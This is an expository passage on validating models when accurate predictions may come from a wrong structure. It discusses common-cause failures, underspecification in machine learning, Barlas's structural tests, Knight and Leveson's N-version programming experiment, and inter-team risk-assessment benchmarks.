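Because the number of breaches often doesn't show whether a model is faulty, the Committee requires banks to document and explain every breach. The 1996 framework lists possible causes: an overseas office whose positions the bank reports incorrectly, a program that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225, markets that stopped moving together as the model assumed they would, or bad luck. Two models with the same number of breaches can have very different faults, and finding those faults requires examining each model's parts.

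## When accurate predictions come from a wrong structure

A good score shows that a model is "compatible with the available data" (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007, *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*). Models with other structures may be compatible with the same data, just as the two versions of the protection system both failed on 1 demand in 10,000. People can often ignore this possibility if they want more predictions of the kind already tested, but not if they need to know about an outcome that has few examples in the record.

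### Two models with the same channel record

Suppose each channel of the protection system still fails on 1 demand in 100, but one tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, that disables both channels together. The shared cause then strikes on 1 demand in 1,000. On the other 999, each channel fails by itself with probability 0.009 / 0.999, or 0.00901. The probability that the whole system fails is

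0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00901² = 0.00108, or 1 in 925.

The original model, which treats the channels as independent, gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail on the same demand. Both models predict about 10 failures in 1,000 demands for each channel alone, so any score calculated from one channel's record will be the same for both models.

The engineer could score the models on joint failures instead. Suppose the system gets through 1,000 demands without one. The probability of that result is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or 0.905, if the channels are independent, and 0.339 if they share a cause. The evidence favours independence by a factor of about 2.7, so an engineer who initially thought the two models equally likely would still give the shared cause a 27 per cent chance. If the engineer also counts single-channel failures, and there are 20 of those and no joint failure, the factor rises only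 to about 3. At ten demands a year, the 1,000 demands would take a century, and reaching a factor of 20 would take about 305 years without a joint failure. A single joint failure among the 1,000 demands would instead favour the shared cause by a factor of about 4.

Whether the difference between the models matters depends on how they are used. A maintenance manager estimating how many channel repairs to budget for can use either one. A regulator who requires fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands would license the system based on the original model, which predicts a failure rate one tenth of that limit, but would refuse it based on the rival model.

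### The case for judging by predictions alone

Some influential writers have argued that validators should look only at predictions. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman (1953) called the comparison of predictions with experience "the only relevant test of the validity of a hypothesis". This gave economists an answer to critics who complained that their theories made unrealistic assumptions about people and firms. But he also held that evidence can only fail to disprove a hypothesis, and that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many do. For example, a tax on a product might raise its price by exactly the amount of the tax because producers in a competitive market will supply any quantity at the same cost, or because their costs rise with output and demand happened to shift by just enough to make up the difference. Friedman would choose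 between such hypotheses by their simplicity and fruitfulness, though he admits that neither has a fully objective definition.

The statistician Leo Breiman reached a similar view after thirteen years as a consultant. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he complained that most statisticians assumed a form for the mechanism behind their data, such as a linear equation with random noise, and then drew conclusions about the world from the fitted coefficients. Those conclusions describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's. The usual checks on the assumed form were also weak. When Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

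Breiman instead treated the mechanism as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on held-back cases. In one consulting project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine without having a chemist examine its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments its molecules break into. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, built a decision tree from 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was 95 per cent accurate for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The same kind of test showed that a model of Los Angeles ozone levels, built on five years of weather data and tested on the next two, gave too many false alarms to be useful.

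This is a strong argument against taking a structure on trust. It also suits the chlorine problem very well, because the agency wanted more answers of the kind already tested, and next year's compounds would follow the same chemistry. Friedman's version suits his own aims less well, because he wanted economics to predict the consequences of "any change in circumstances", and a record from before the change does not test those predictions. In the tax example, both hypotheses fit the first tax perfectly. If the government then adds a second tax and demand does not change, the first hypothesis implies that the price will rise by the full amount again, while the second implies a smaller rise.

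### Changing the system

The same problem arises when someone tries to improve the protection system. Suppose the plant's owner considers adding a third channel that also fails on 1 demand in 100. If all three channels fail independently, the failure probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If the shared cause disables the third channel too, it falls only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. Moving one cabinet out of reach of the flood would not change the failure probability under the original model, but would cut it to about 1 in 11,000 under the rival model. The two models therefore favour different improvements, and a century of records for the existing channels would barely help the owner choose between them.

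In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised the same objection to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The relationships in those models, Lucas argued, depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so they will change when the policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and inflation gives the standard illustration. Suppose that in truth

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

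with everything in per cent. For thirty years the central bank aims for 2 per cent inflation, the public expects 2 per cent, and actual inflation wanders between 0 and 4. A modeller who leaves out expectations will fit

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

which is exactly right for all thirty years and would pass any test on held-back data from them. The government then raises inflation to 6 per cent, because the fitted equation implies that unemployment will fall to 3 per cent. Once the public expects 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5. The modeller measured the relationship correctly, but it held only while nobody tried to exploit it.

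People also change natural systems, even though these systems do not form expectations. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes notes that the unforeseen changes that spoiled old groundwater forecasts often came from human activities such as pumping, irrigation and the growth of towns.

### Many parameter sets, one river

A model with the right equations can still have the wrong parameters. In hydrology, many different parameter sets often reproduce the same river record equally well. Hydrologists call this equifinality, a term Keith Beven popularised in the field.

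A toy version shows how it arises. Suppose the flood flow in a river equals the rainfall, times the area of land that sheds water quickly into the river, times the share of the rain on that land that runs off. Hydrologists can measure the rain and the flow, but the record constrains only the product of the other two numbers. If that product is 20 square kilometres, then 25 square kilometres shedding 80 per cent of their rain give the same flow in every storm as 100 square kilometres shedding 20 per cent. A longer record does not help. Now suppose a town paves over 10 square kilometres of this land, so that all the rain on them runs off:

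| Area shedding water | Share that runs off | Product before paving | Product after paving | Rise in flood flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 80% | 20 km² | 22 km² | 10% |
| 40 km² | 50% | 20 km² | 25 km² | 25% |
| 100 km² | 20% | 20 km² | 28 km² | 40% |

Beven's remedy is for the hydrologist to try many parameter sets, keep all those that fit the record acceptably instead of only the best one, and report the whole range of their forecasts, which here is a rise of 10 to 40 per cent. Reporting the range is more honest about the uncertainty than giving a single figure, but the range covers only the structures that the hydrologist thought to try. A different kind of measurement, such as a survey of which fields are waterlogged after a storm, could narrow it in a way that more years of flow data could not.

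Epidemics are similar in their early weeks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated one with a standard model that has two parameters: the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease, and the average number of days D for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is

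1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = β × D,

which comes to 6 per cent for the first pair and 30 per cent for the second. In the researchers' own simulation, two pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The data came from the model itself, so the fault could not lie in the equations. Real forecasters get around the problem with outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

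### Moving to new conditions

D'Amour and colleagues used the epidemic to introduce a problem they had found throughout machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training. To see how much such models differ on other data, they trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the network's starting values.

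On held-back photographs of the usual kind, the 50 networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The wider spread matters more here than the lower average, because it means that some networks were much more accurate than others on these images, and their ordinary scores were almost no help in predicting which. On a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings, two of the networks typically disagreed on 51 per cent of the images, compared with 16 per cent on the ordinary test.

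The team found the same thing in a model designed for clinical use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two versions that differed only in their seed had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital that had checked calibration on its existing cameras could not have known which version would stay well calibrated on a new type.

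These networks are old by the standards of the field, but the same difficulty affects comparisons between newer models. Earlier researchers had estimated that in 86 per cent of medical-imaging papers claiming a better classifier, the probability of a false claim exceeded 5 per cent. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this estimate ignored differences between seeds. Including them means researchers need more evidence to call one model better than another.

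New conditions can also be more extreme versions of old ones. Oreskes describes the 1997 Red River flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The US National Weather Service had issued two outlooks, one with a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and the other with a crest of 49 feet if some did. Residents prepared for up to 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet, higher than ever before, and caused between 1 and 2 billion dollars of damage. The Weather Service makes about 10 million forecasts a year and has been correcting its models against outcomes for decades, but none of those outcomes was a Red River flood that high.

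### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Oreskes points out that Ptolemy's system, which wrongly put the earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than Copernicus's did. It remained more accurate for decades, until Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses. Ptolemaic astronomers had tuned their model by adding small circles to the planets' paths whenever the predictions went wrong. Judged by the predictive accuracy that could be measured in the sixteenth century, they were right to prefer it.

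In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used orbits to test whether a neural network that predicts well has learned the mechanism behind its data. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen.

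The researchers then trained the network a little further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. They also used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the network's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

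Despite this result, networks of this kind may be able to learn the mechanism. In a direct reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original team encoded positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

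With 100 past positions, the network behaved like Kepler. The researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two past positions, this reversed, and they could read the force almost perfectly. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration,

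so a network that can use only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force, to get the next one right. Vafa and colleagues had already warned about this kind of evidence: being able to read a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it. Even so, the difference between the two networks is clear, and the one that fitted ellipses predicted the orbits more accurately, because a long record averages out noise. A validator who chose between them by score would pick the ellipse-fitter. That would be the right choice for predicting more orbits like these, and probably the wrong one if a second star entered the system.

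AI agents can also succeed at a task despite a faulty internal model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of agent that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions. The agents performed simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of the three often earned high scores even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one of these agents, the correlation between score and predictive accuracy across 30 tasks was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then removed the parts of that agent trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its internal model alone. Scores dropped sharply where the model was inaccurate. The removed parts had been compensating for the model's errors, so those errors could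 not be detected from the agent's original scores alone.

### Combinations missing from the record

A long record can still contain very few of the combinations that cause accidents. Suppose a plant has ten safeguards, each of which fails independently on 1 demand in 100. In 1,000 demands, each safeguard will fail about ten times, enough to roughly estimate its failure rate. But the safeguards form 45 pairs, and only about four of the demands will involve two failures at once. For the other 41 or so pairs, the engineer's estimate of the joint failure rate will come entirely from the model's structure, and scoring the model's predictions against the record won't test it.

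More experience would slowly fill some of those gaps, but not all of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes combinations that have not turned up yet from combinations that never occur while the system runs normally. In the paper's simplest setting, every variable is yes or no, and a model is a table that lists the outcome for each combination. If ten combinations never occur, 2¹⁰ (1,024) different models fit the data perfectly, however much data arrives. The researchers prove that nobody can guarantee a correct choice among such models from observation alone.

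The researchers demonstrated this with images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour always went with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on images held back from training. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, producing combinations of shape and colour that never appeared in the original images. On the edited images, the networks' answers differed from the answer given by the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a rule based on colour.

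As a remedy, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose finding a change on which the remaining models disagree, making that change to the real system, discarding the models that predicted its effect wrongly, and repeating until the remaining models agree about every permitted change. This took an average of 13.6 changes per image. The remaining models are then guaranteed to be right about every permitted change, but only if the true structure was among the candidates at the start. In tests where a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning. Making twenty more changes, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees.

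### When a prediction record is enough

A record of accurate predictions is enough to base a decision on if future cases will resemble the test cases and the test cases include enough of the events that matter. Oreskes finds that science's most successful predictions come mainly from systems that meet both conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the minute because only three bodies are involved, their sizes and orbits hardly change, and people have recorded their movements for millennia. Weather is far more complicated, but it happens every day, so forecasters discover their mistakes quickly.

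Breiman's chlorine test also met both conditions, since the 5,000 held-back compounds included many with chlorine and many without. A bank's daily loss limit is breached on 1 day in 100, so it takes several years to meet the second condition, and by then it may no longer meet the first. For the protection system, each channel's log contains enough failures to forecast next year's repairs, provided that nobody alters the equipment. But the logs contain no joint failures, so estimating the failure probability of the whole system requires evidence about what the two channels have in common.

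A validator can check the second condition by counting events, but past scores cannot establish the first, because it is a claim about the future. The maintenance manager who expects a rate of ten failures per 1,000 demands to continue is assuming that the components will not wear out together and that the demands will not become harsher.

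## Testing a model's structure

An engineer whose logs contain no joint failures has to examine the equipment to find what the two channels share, then check that the model includes it. System dynamics, a field that simulates feedback in populations, companies and economies, has an unusually explicit procedure for such checks. Its models are meant to describe causes, so a critic can refute one by showing that one equation conflicts with a known cause, even if the model's output matches the record.

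Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, divides validation into three stages. The validator tests each equation directly, then runs the model under conditions chosen to expose structural flaws, and finally compares its output with the record of the system's ordinary behaviour. If the model fails either of the first two stages, the modeller has to change its structure. Barlas rules out ad hoc parameter changes here because they could hide the flaw.

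### Checking each equation

Direct tests need no simulation. The validator compares each equation with evidence from the system itself or with established knowledge of similar systems. A model of an epidemic might contain the equation

new infections per month = contacts per month × infections per contact,

where the contacts are those between contagious and susceptible people. The validator asks whether infection really works this way, and whether "infections per contact" stands for something real and has a realistic value. The units have to balance without a scaling constant that means nothing in real life. The equation also has to make sense at extremes. With no contagious people there are no such contacts, so it correctly gives no new infections. An equation that still gave five a month would be wrong, however well it fitted ordinary months.

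The same tests work on a fault tree. To check whether two channels under an AND gate are independent, the validator traces the power cables, notes which rooms hold the cabinets and asks whether the same technician adjusts both sensors. Each failure probability should come from data on similar equipment in similar service. These direct tests examine structure more directly than any others, but they are informal and qualitative, as Barlas concedes in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, so their results are hard to communicate to anyone who did not take part.

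### Running the model under unusual conditions

The next tests are more formal because the validator can plot and compare their output. In an extreme-condition test, the validator sets a parameter to an extreme value and compares the model's behaviour with what the real system did, or would do, in that condition. A system's behaviour is often easier to predict at extremes than in ordinary operation. In a sensitivity test, the validator identifies the parameters that strongly affect the model's behaviour and checks whether the real system would react as strongly. A modified-behaviour test needs data from a changed version of the system, such as a plant that ran for a year with one safeguard removed. The validator makes the same change to the model and checks whether its behaviour changes in the same way.

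If a model passes, modellers then compare its output with the ordinary record. In system dynamics, they compare patterns, such as trends, periods and the size of swings, and do not expect the model to match each data point. Barlas distrusts significance tests here, partly because successive outputs of a simulation are correlated and the usual tests assume independent data. These tests also start from the hypothesis that model and system agree, so a pass may mean only that there were too few data to reveal a difference. Martens and Put (1999), in *A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation*, point out the opposite problem: every model contains some error, so with enough data a significance test will reject any model, however small its error.

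A probabilistic model is compared with the record using the scores and calibration checks described earlier. A weather forecaster can reasonably start with those and look for structural causes when the scores are poor. Barlas's order, which tests structure first, suits models with few recorded outcomes.

### Three models with planted flaws

Barlas used a simulated epidemic as the real system to check whether these tests detect real flaws. People in the simulation catch a disease, recover, stay immune for a time and become susceptible again. Cases rise and fall about every 32 months, on top of an upward trend caused by births. Barlas built three models of this system with deliberate errors in each, and all three matched its ordinary behaviour well enough to pass the standard comparisons.

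The first model replaced births and deaths with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month. Barlas tested it by making recovery practically impossible. Cases shot up in both the simulated system and the model. In the simulated system they then declined steadily, because people with recognisable disease had no children and the population shrank. In the model they kept growing in long, mild cycles, because the inflow continued regardless of how many people were ill.

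The second model wrongly made immunity permanent, which removed the cause of the cycles. Barlas restored the cycles by tuning the birth rate and other parameters until new susceptible people arrived fast enough to produce similar waves. When Barlas halved fertility, the simulated system only grew more slowly, but the time between waves in the model rose from 35 months to 60. With no births or deaths, the simulated system kept cycling, while the model produced a single wave.

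The third model made many small simplifications, such as omitting delays and merging two groups of contagious people. Lengthening the immune period by half barely affected the simulated system but caused huge, growing swings in the model.

| Planted flaw | Ordinary record | Extreme condition | Sensitivity | Modified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths replaced by a fixed inflow | Passed | Failed | Passed | Slight mismatch |
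| Permanent immunity, with other parameters tuned to compensate | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Many small simplifications | Passed | Failed | Failed | Mostly passed |

Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Barlas chose both the flaws and the tests. Barlas could also find the correct result by running the simulated system with recovery switched off. Someone validating a real epidemic model would have to predict that result from theory and expert opinion, and might share the modeller's misconception.

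### What sensitivity analysis can find

More commonly, analysts use sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs deserve the most attention. They vary the inputs over their plausible ranges and record how the output changes.

Take a cooling system with three pumps, any one of which is enough. Each fails on 1 demand in 50, and all three draw water through a single intake that blocks on 1 demand in 2,000. If these failures are independent, the system fails on about 508 demands in a million, almost all because the intake blocks. Doubling the probability of a blockage raises the total to about 1,008, but doubling the failure probability of all three pumps raises it only to about 564. The owner should therefore study the intake before buying better pumps.

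Suppose the modeller forgot the intake. The model then gives 8 failures per million demands. Doubling one pump's failure probability raises this to 16, and doubling all three raises it to 64. The joint change is the more realistic test, because the three figures probably come from the same source and would be wrong together. But even 64 is only about an eighth of the true figure. Sensitivity analysis varies only the parts that are in the model, so it can't find a missing one.

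Barlas's version can sometimes give a clue to missing structure, because it compares the model's sensitivity with the real system's. The second model's exaggerated response to fertility suggested that births were compensating for some missing mechanism. But the first model lacked births and deaths and still passed. A partial remedy is to vary the structure as well, by running rival models with different connections and reporting how far their results differ. Rae and colleagues count failure to consider rival models as a flaw in a risk assessment, and say that in their experience assessments rarely show how sensitive the result is to each uncertainty.

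### Missing scenarios

Omitting a scenario, as with the forgotten intake, is the error that most consistently makes a risk model too optimistic. The total risk is a sum over scenarios, so leaving one out can only lower the estimate, whereas a wrong probability can make it too high or too low.

Such omissions are common. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy that compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents that followed. The analyses had missed a significant number of hazards. They were best at anticipating physical failures and worst at anticipating problems of management and design. *Weaknesses and Failures of Risk Assessment* (Oberkampf, 2011), a talk given after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, listed similar gaps in the analysis of well-known disasters. Analysts had failed to recognise what the operators might do at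 Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and what a large tsunami would do at Fukushima. According to Rae and colleagues, Fukushima's designers had allowed for a wave of 5.7 metres, although modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible. The wave that caused the accident was 14 metres high.

Some accidents happen without any component failing. Rae and colleagues mention the loss of the Mars Polar Lander and the failed launch of Ariane 501, in which every component behaved as specified but the combination was dangerous. A fault tree built only from component failures cannot represent such accidents.

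Analysts can search for scenarios by working backwards from an unwanted event, working forwards from each possible deviation in flow or pressure, or going through a checklist of past accidents. A checklist is good at finding dangerous end states but may miss some of the routes to them. Simulating the system over time finds more of these routes. None of these methods can show that a list is complete, although a reviewer can show that it is incomplete by finding one overlooked hazard. The reviewer can also check whether the analysis covers start-up, maintenance, software, human error and natural disasters, and whether it states what it leaves out.

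### Assumed independence

A model that includes every relevant part can still be far too optimistic if it multiplies the probabilities of failures that are not independent. Rae and colleagues saw an assessment that gave a mechanical containment system a failure probability of 1 in 10⁷². It assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and a failure probability of one in a million for each bolt would give that result. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, finds the same assumption in event trees for oil and gas installations. Analysts multiply the probabilities that gas detection, shutdown and fire-fighting water will each fail, although the same maintenance budget, weather or incompetent technician may affect all three.

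Software engineers hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the A310. If the programs fail independently, each additional one multiplies the chance of a joint failure by its own small chance of failing.

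The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

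Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on an average of 0.3 cases.

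About half of all the faults found involved two or more programs. The students had not copied each other, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers.

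One explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Write θ for the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on a particular input. Two programmers who work separately will both produce a program that fails on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The probability that both programs fail on an input is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 1 input in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

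The same algebra applies to hardware. If both channels of a protection system are more likely to fail in the heat of a fire, they will fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, even if they share no cable, room or technician. Validators will miss this dependence if they look only for shared components, so they also need to examine the operational profile.

Writing several versions still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and that an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures about 54-fold, but the reduction would have been about 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less effective than the theory predicts.

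Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that their programmers were students and that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). They replied that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others, and that a million unusual radar events would take about twenty years to occur in service. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently, but it can't show how strongly other programs' failures will be linked.

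The question matters in practice again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Implementations written by the same model may well fail on the same difficult inputs, so anyone who relies on a vote among them should first measure how often they fail together.

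### Failure data that do not fit

A model can have the right parts and connections and still use numbers from a different kind of event than the one it predicts. Miller argues that this is normal in oil and gas. Most recorded leaks are small ones from worn seals, ageing gaskets and badly fitted instrument connections. Major accidents usually have other causes, such as brittle fracture, overpressure or a design error. Large leaks are rare, so analysts fit a curve to leaks of all sizes and use it to estimate how often large ones occur. Miller compares this to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold.

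The way people record data can also distort the model's structure. Leak databases usually list leaks by type of equipment, so analysts calculate an installation's risk by counting its flanges, pumps and valves. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform involved a loosely fitted cover on a flange where workers had removed a relief valve for maintenance. Miller argues that counting this as a flange failure hides the causes, including errors in the permit system and a poor handover between shifts. Some companies have replaced flanges with welded joints to lower their calculated risk, even though flanges make it easier to isolate and inspect safety equipment.

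The examples do not justify Miller's recommendation to give up quantified risk assessment, which Miller did after ten years of practising it. Gasket data are suitable for estimating gasket leaks, and a reviewer can find a mismatch between data and estimate by asking which events produced each number.

A similar problem arises with common-cause failures, which are so rare that no single country's experience covers all the relevant kinds, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, through which countries pool their records. An analyst who uses pooled data has to judge whether a failure at a foreign plant could happen at this one. The analyst may also have to adjust for a different number of redundant parts, because knowing how often one cause disables both pumps in a two-pump system is not enough to work out how often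 it would disable all four in a larger one. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a report by one participant in a European comparison of methods, notes that mistakes in this step can produce extremely pessimistic results, though badly matched data can also make results too optimistic.

### Separate teams, one plant

Having several teams model the same plant independently can show how much these choices matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised a series of such exercises in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists their subjects as system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and sequences of events. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the common-cause exercise, in which ten teams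 analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an early exercise in which teams estimated system reliability. The error range each team gave for its own estimate was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A reader who saw only one of the analyses would have thought the answer much more certain than it was.

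Lauridsen and colleagues reported on a later exercise called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline and loading points for ships and trucks. They worked from the same documents and could visit the site once. Six of them calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, and for some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

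Some of the disagreement came from unclear questions. For one 10-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres, and periods of use ranging from 20 hours a year to all year round. The organisers fixed such details and the teams recalculated:

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch ammonia pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
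| Failure of the ship loading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck loading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

After that, the estimates for seven of the eleven accidents agreed to within a factor of about 100. The remaining differences came from using different databases, choosing different figures from the same database, and including different causes of failure.

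The estimates for the truck loading arm show why a majority is not always right. Five teams gave estimates within a factor of 40 of each other. The sixth divided the accident into mechanical rupture, a truck moving off too early, a defective flange and a faulty connection. It found data only for the rupture and had to guess the rest, and those guesses largely determined its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may well have been too high. But trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected, and agreement among teams that used only a generic failure rate doesn't show that they accounted for this.

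The teams that calculated probabilities agreed better on rankings. All six placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and most placed failure of the ship loading arm among the most likely. The seventh team counted the independent safeguards that had to fail, without estimating how reliable each one was, and reached the opposite ranking for both. The other six may therefore have agreed partly because they shared a method.

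Estimates of the consequences varied too. If a ship's tank ruptured, the teams estimated that 8 to 60 per cent of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water and that a dangerous concentration would reach between 185 and 3,100 metres. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the steel tank vanished and released everything into the air. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. These differences would affect where people could build houses. One team estimated that a permanent resident would face a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of death at an average distance of 125 metres from the plant, while another put that distance at 1,310 metres.

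Rae and colleagues found differences of up to six orders of magnitude across several exercises of this kind, compared with four for the accident frequencies in the ASSURANCE report. They conclude that quantified risk assessment in general is not accurate enough to support claims about absolute risk. Their reasoning is sound, because when a method gives teams very different answers, those answers can't all be right. Agreement between teams would not show that the method is accurate, though, since they could all reach the same wrong answer.

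Teams can even reach similar conclusions with different models. In RIVM and INERIS's *Benchmark studie voor een opslag van ontvlambare vloeistoffen*, Dutch and French analysts assessed the same store of flammable liquids. They used different accident scenarios and assigned them different probabilities, yet largely agreed on where to restrict building. That agreement may be enough for planning, but a validator should still check whether the differences cancelled by chance.

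For some parts of a risk model, the teams' results can be compared with measurements, which is better than comparing them only with each other. In *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, 21 teams simulated ammonia releases from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s in which sensors had recorded the concentrations downwind. Such trials can show which models predict the spread of a cloud well, but not how often a loading arm breaks.

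### What a reviewer looks for

Most risk models never go through an exercise like ASSURANCE, and depend on one reviewer reading one report. Rae and colleagues wrote their "maturity model" for such a reviewer. It lists 78 flaws, sorted into levels by how badly they undermine an assessment. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws from lower levels.

At Level One, the report lacks details needed to reconstruct the work, such as which version of the design the analysts studied, the boundary of the system or the method. At Level Two, the errors are larger than the uncertainty the assessment was meant to measure. Examples are ignoring human error or natural disasters, assuming without evidence that a safeguard works, and using unrealistic data. At Level Three, the errors are about as large as that uncertainty, and the reviewer checks for false assumptions of independence,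 weak use of expert opinion, and historical data from systems that may not be comparable. At Level Four, the only remaining issues are ones on which competent experts could reasonably disagree. Rae and colleagues add an ideal level that nobody can reach.

The order saves effort, because debating a failure rate is pointless if the report does not list the components the rate covers. Reviewers can also spot some flaws from the results alone. A predicted accident rate far below the known one is suspicious, as is a result that exactly meets the regulator's target.

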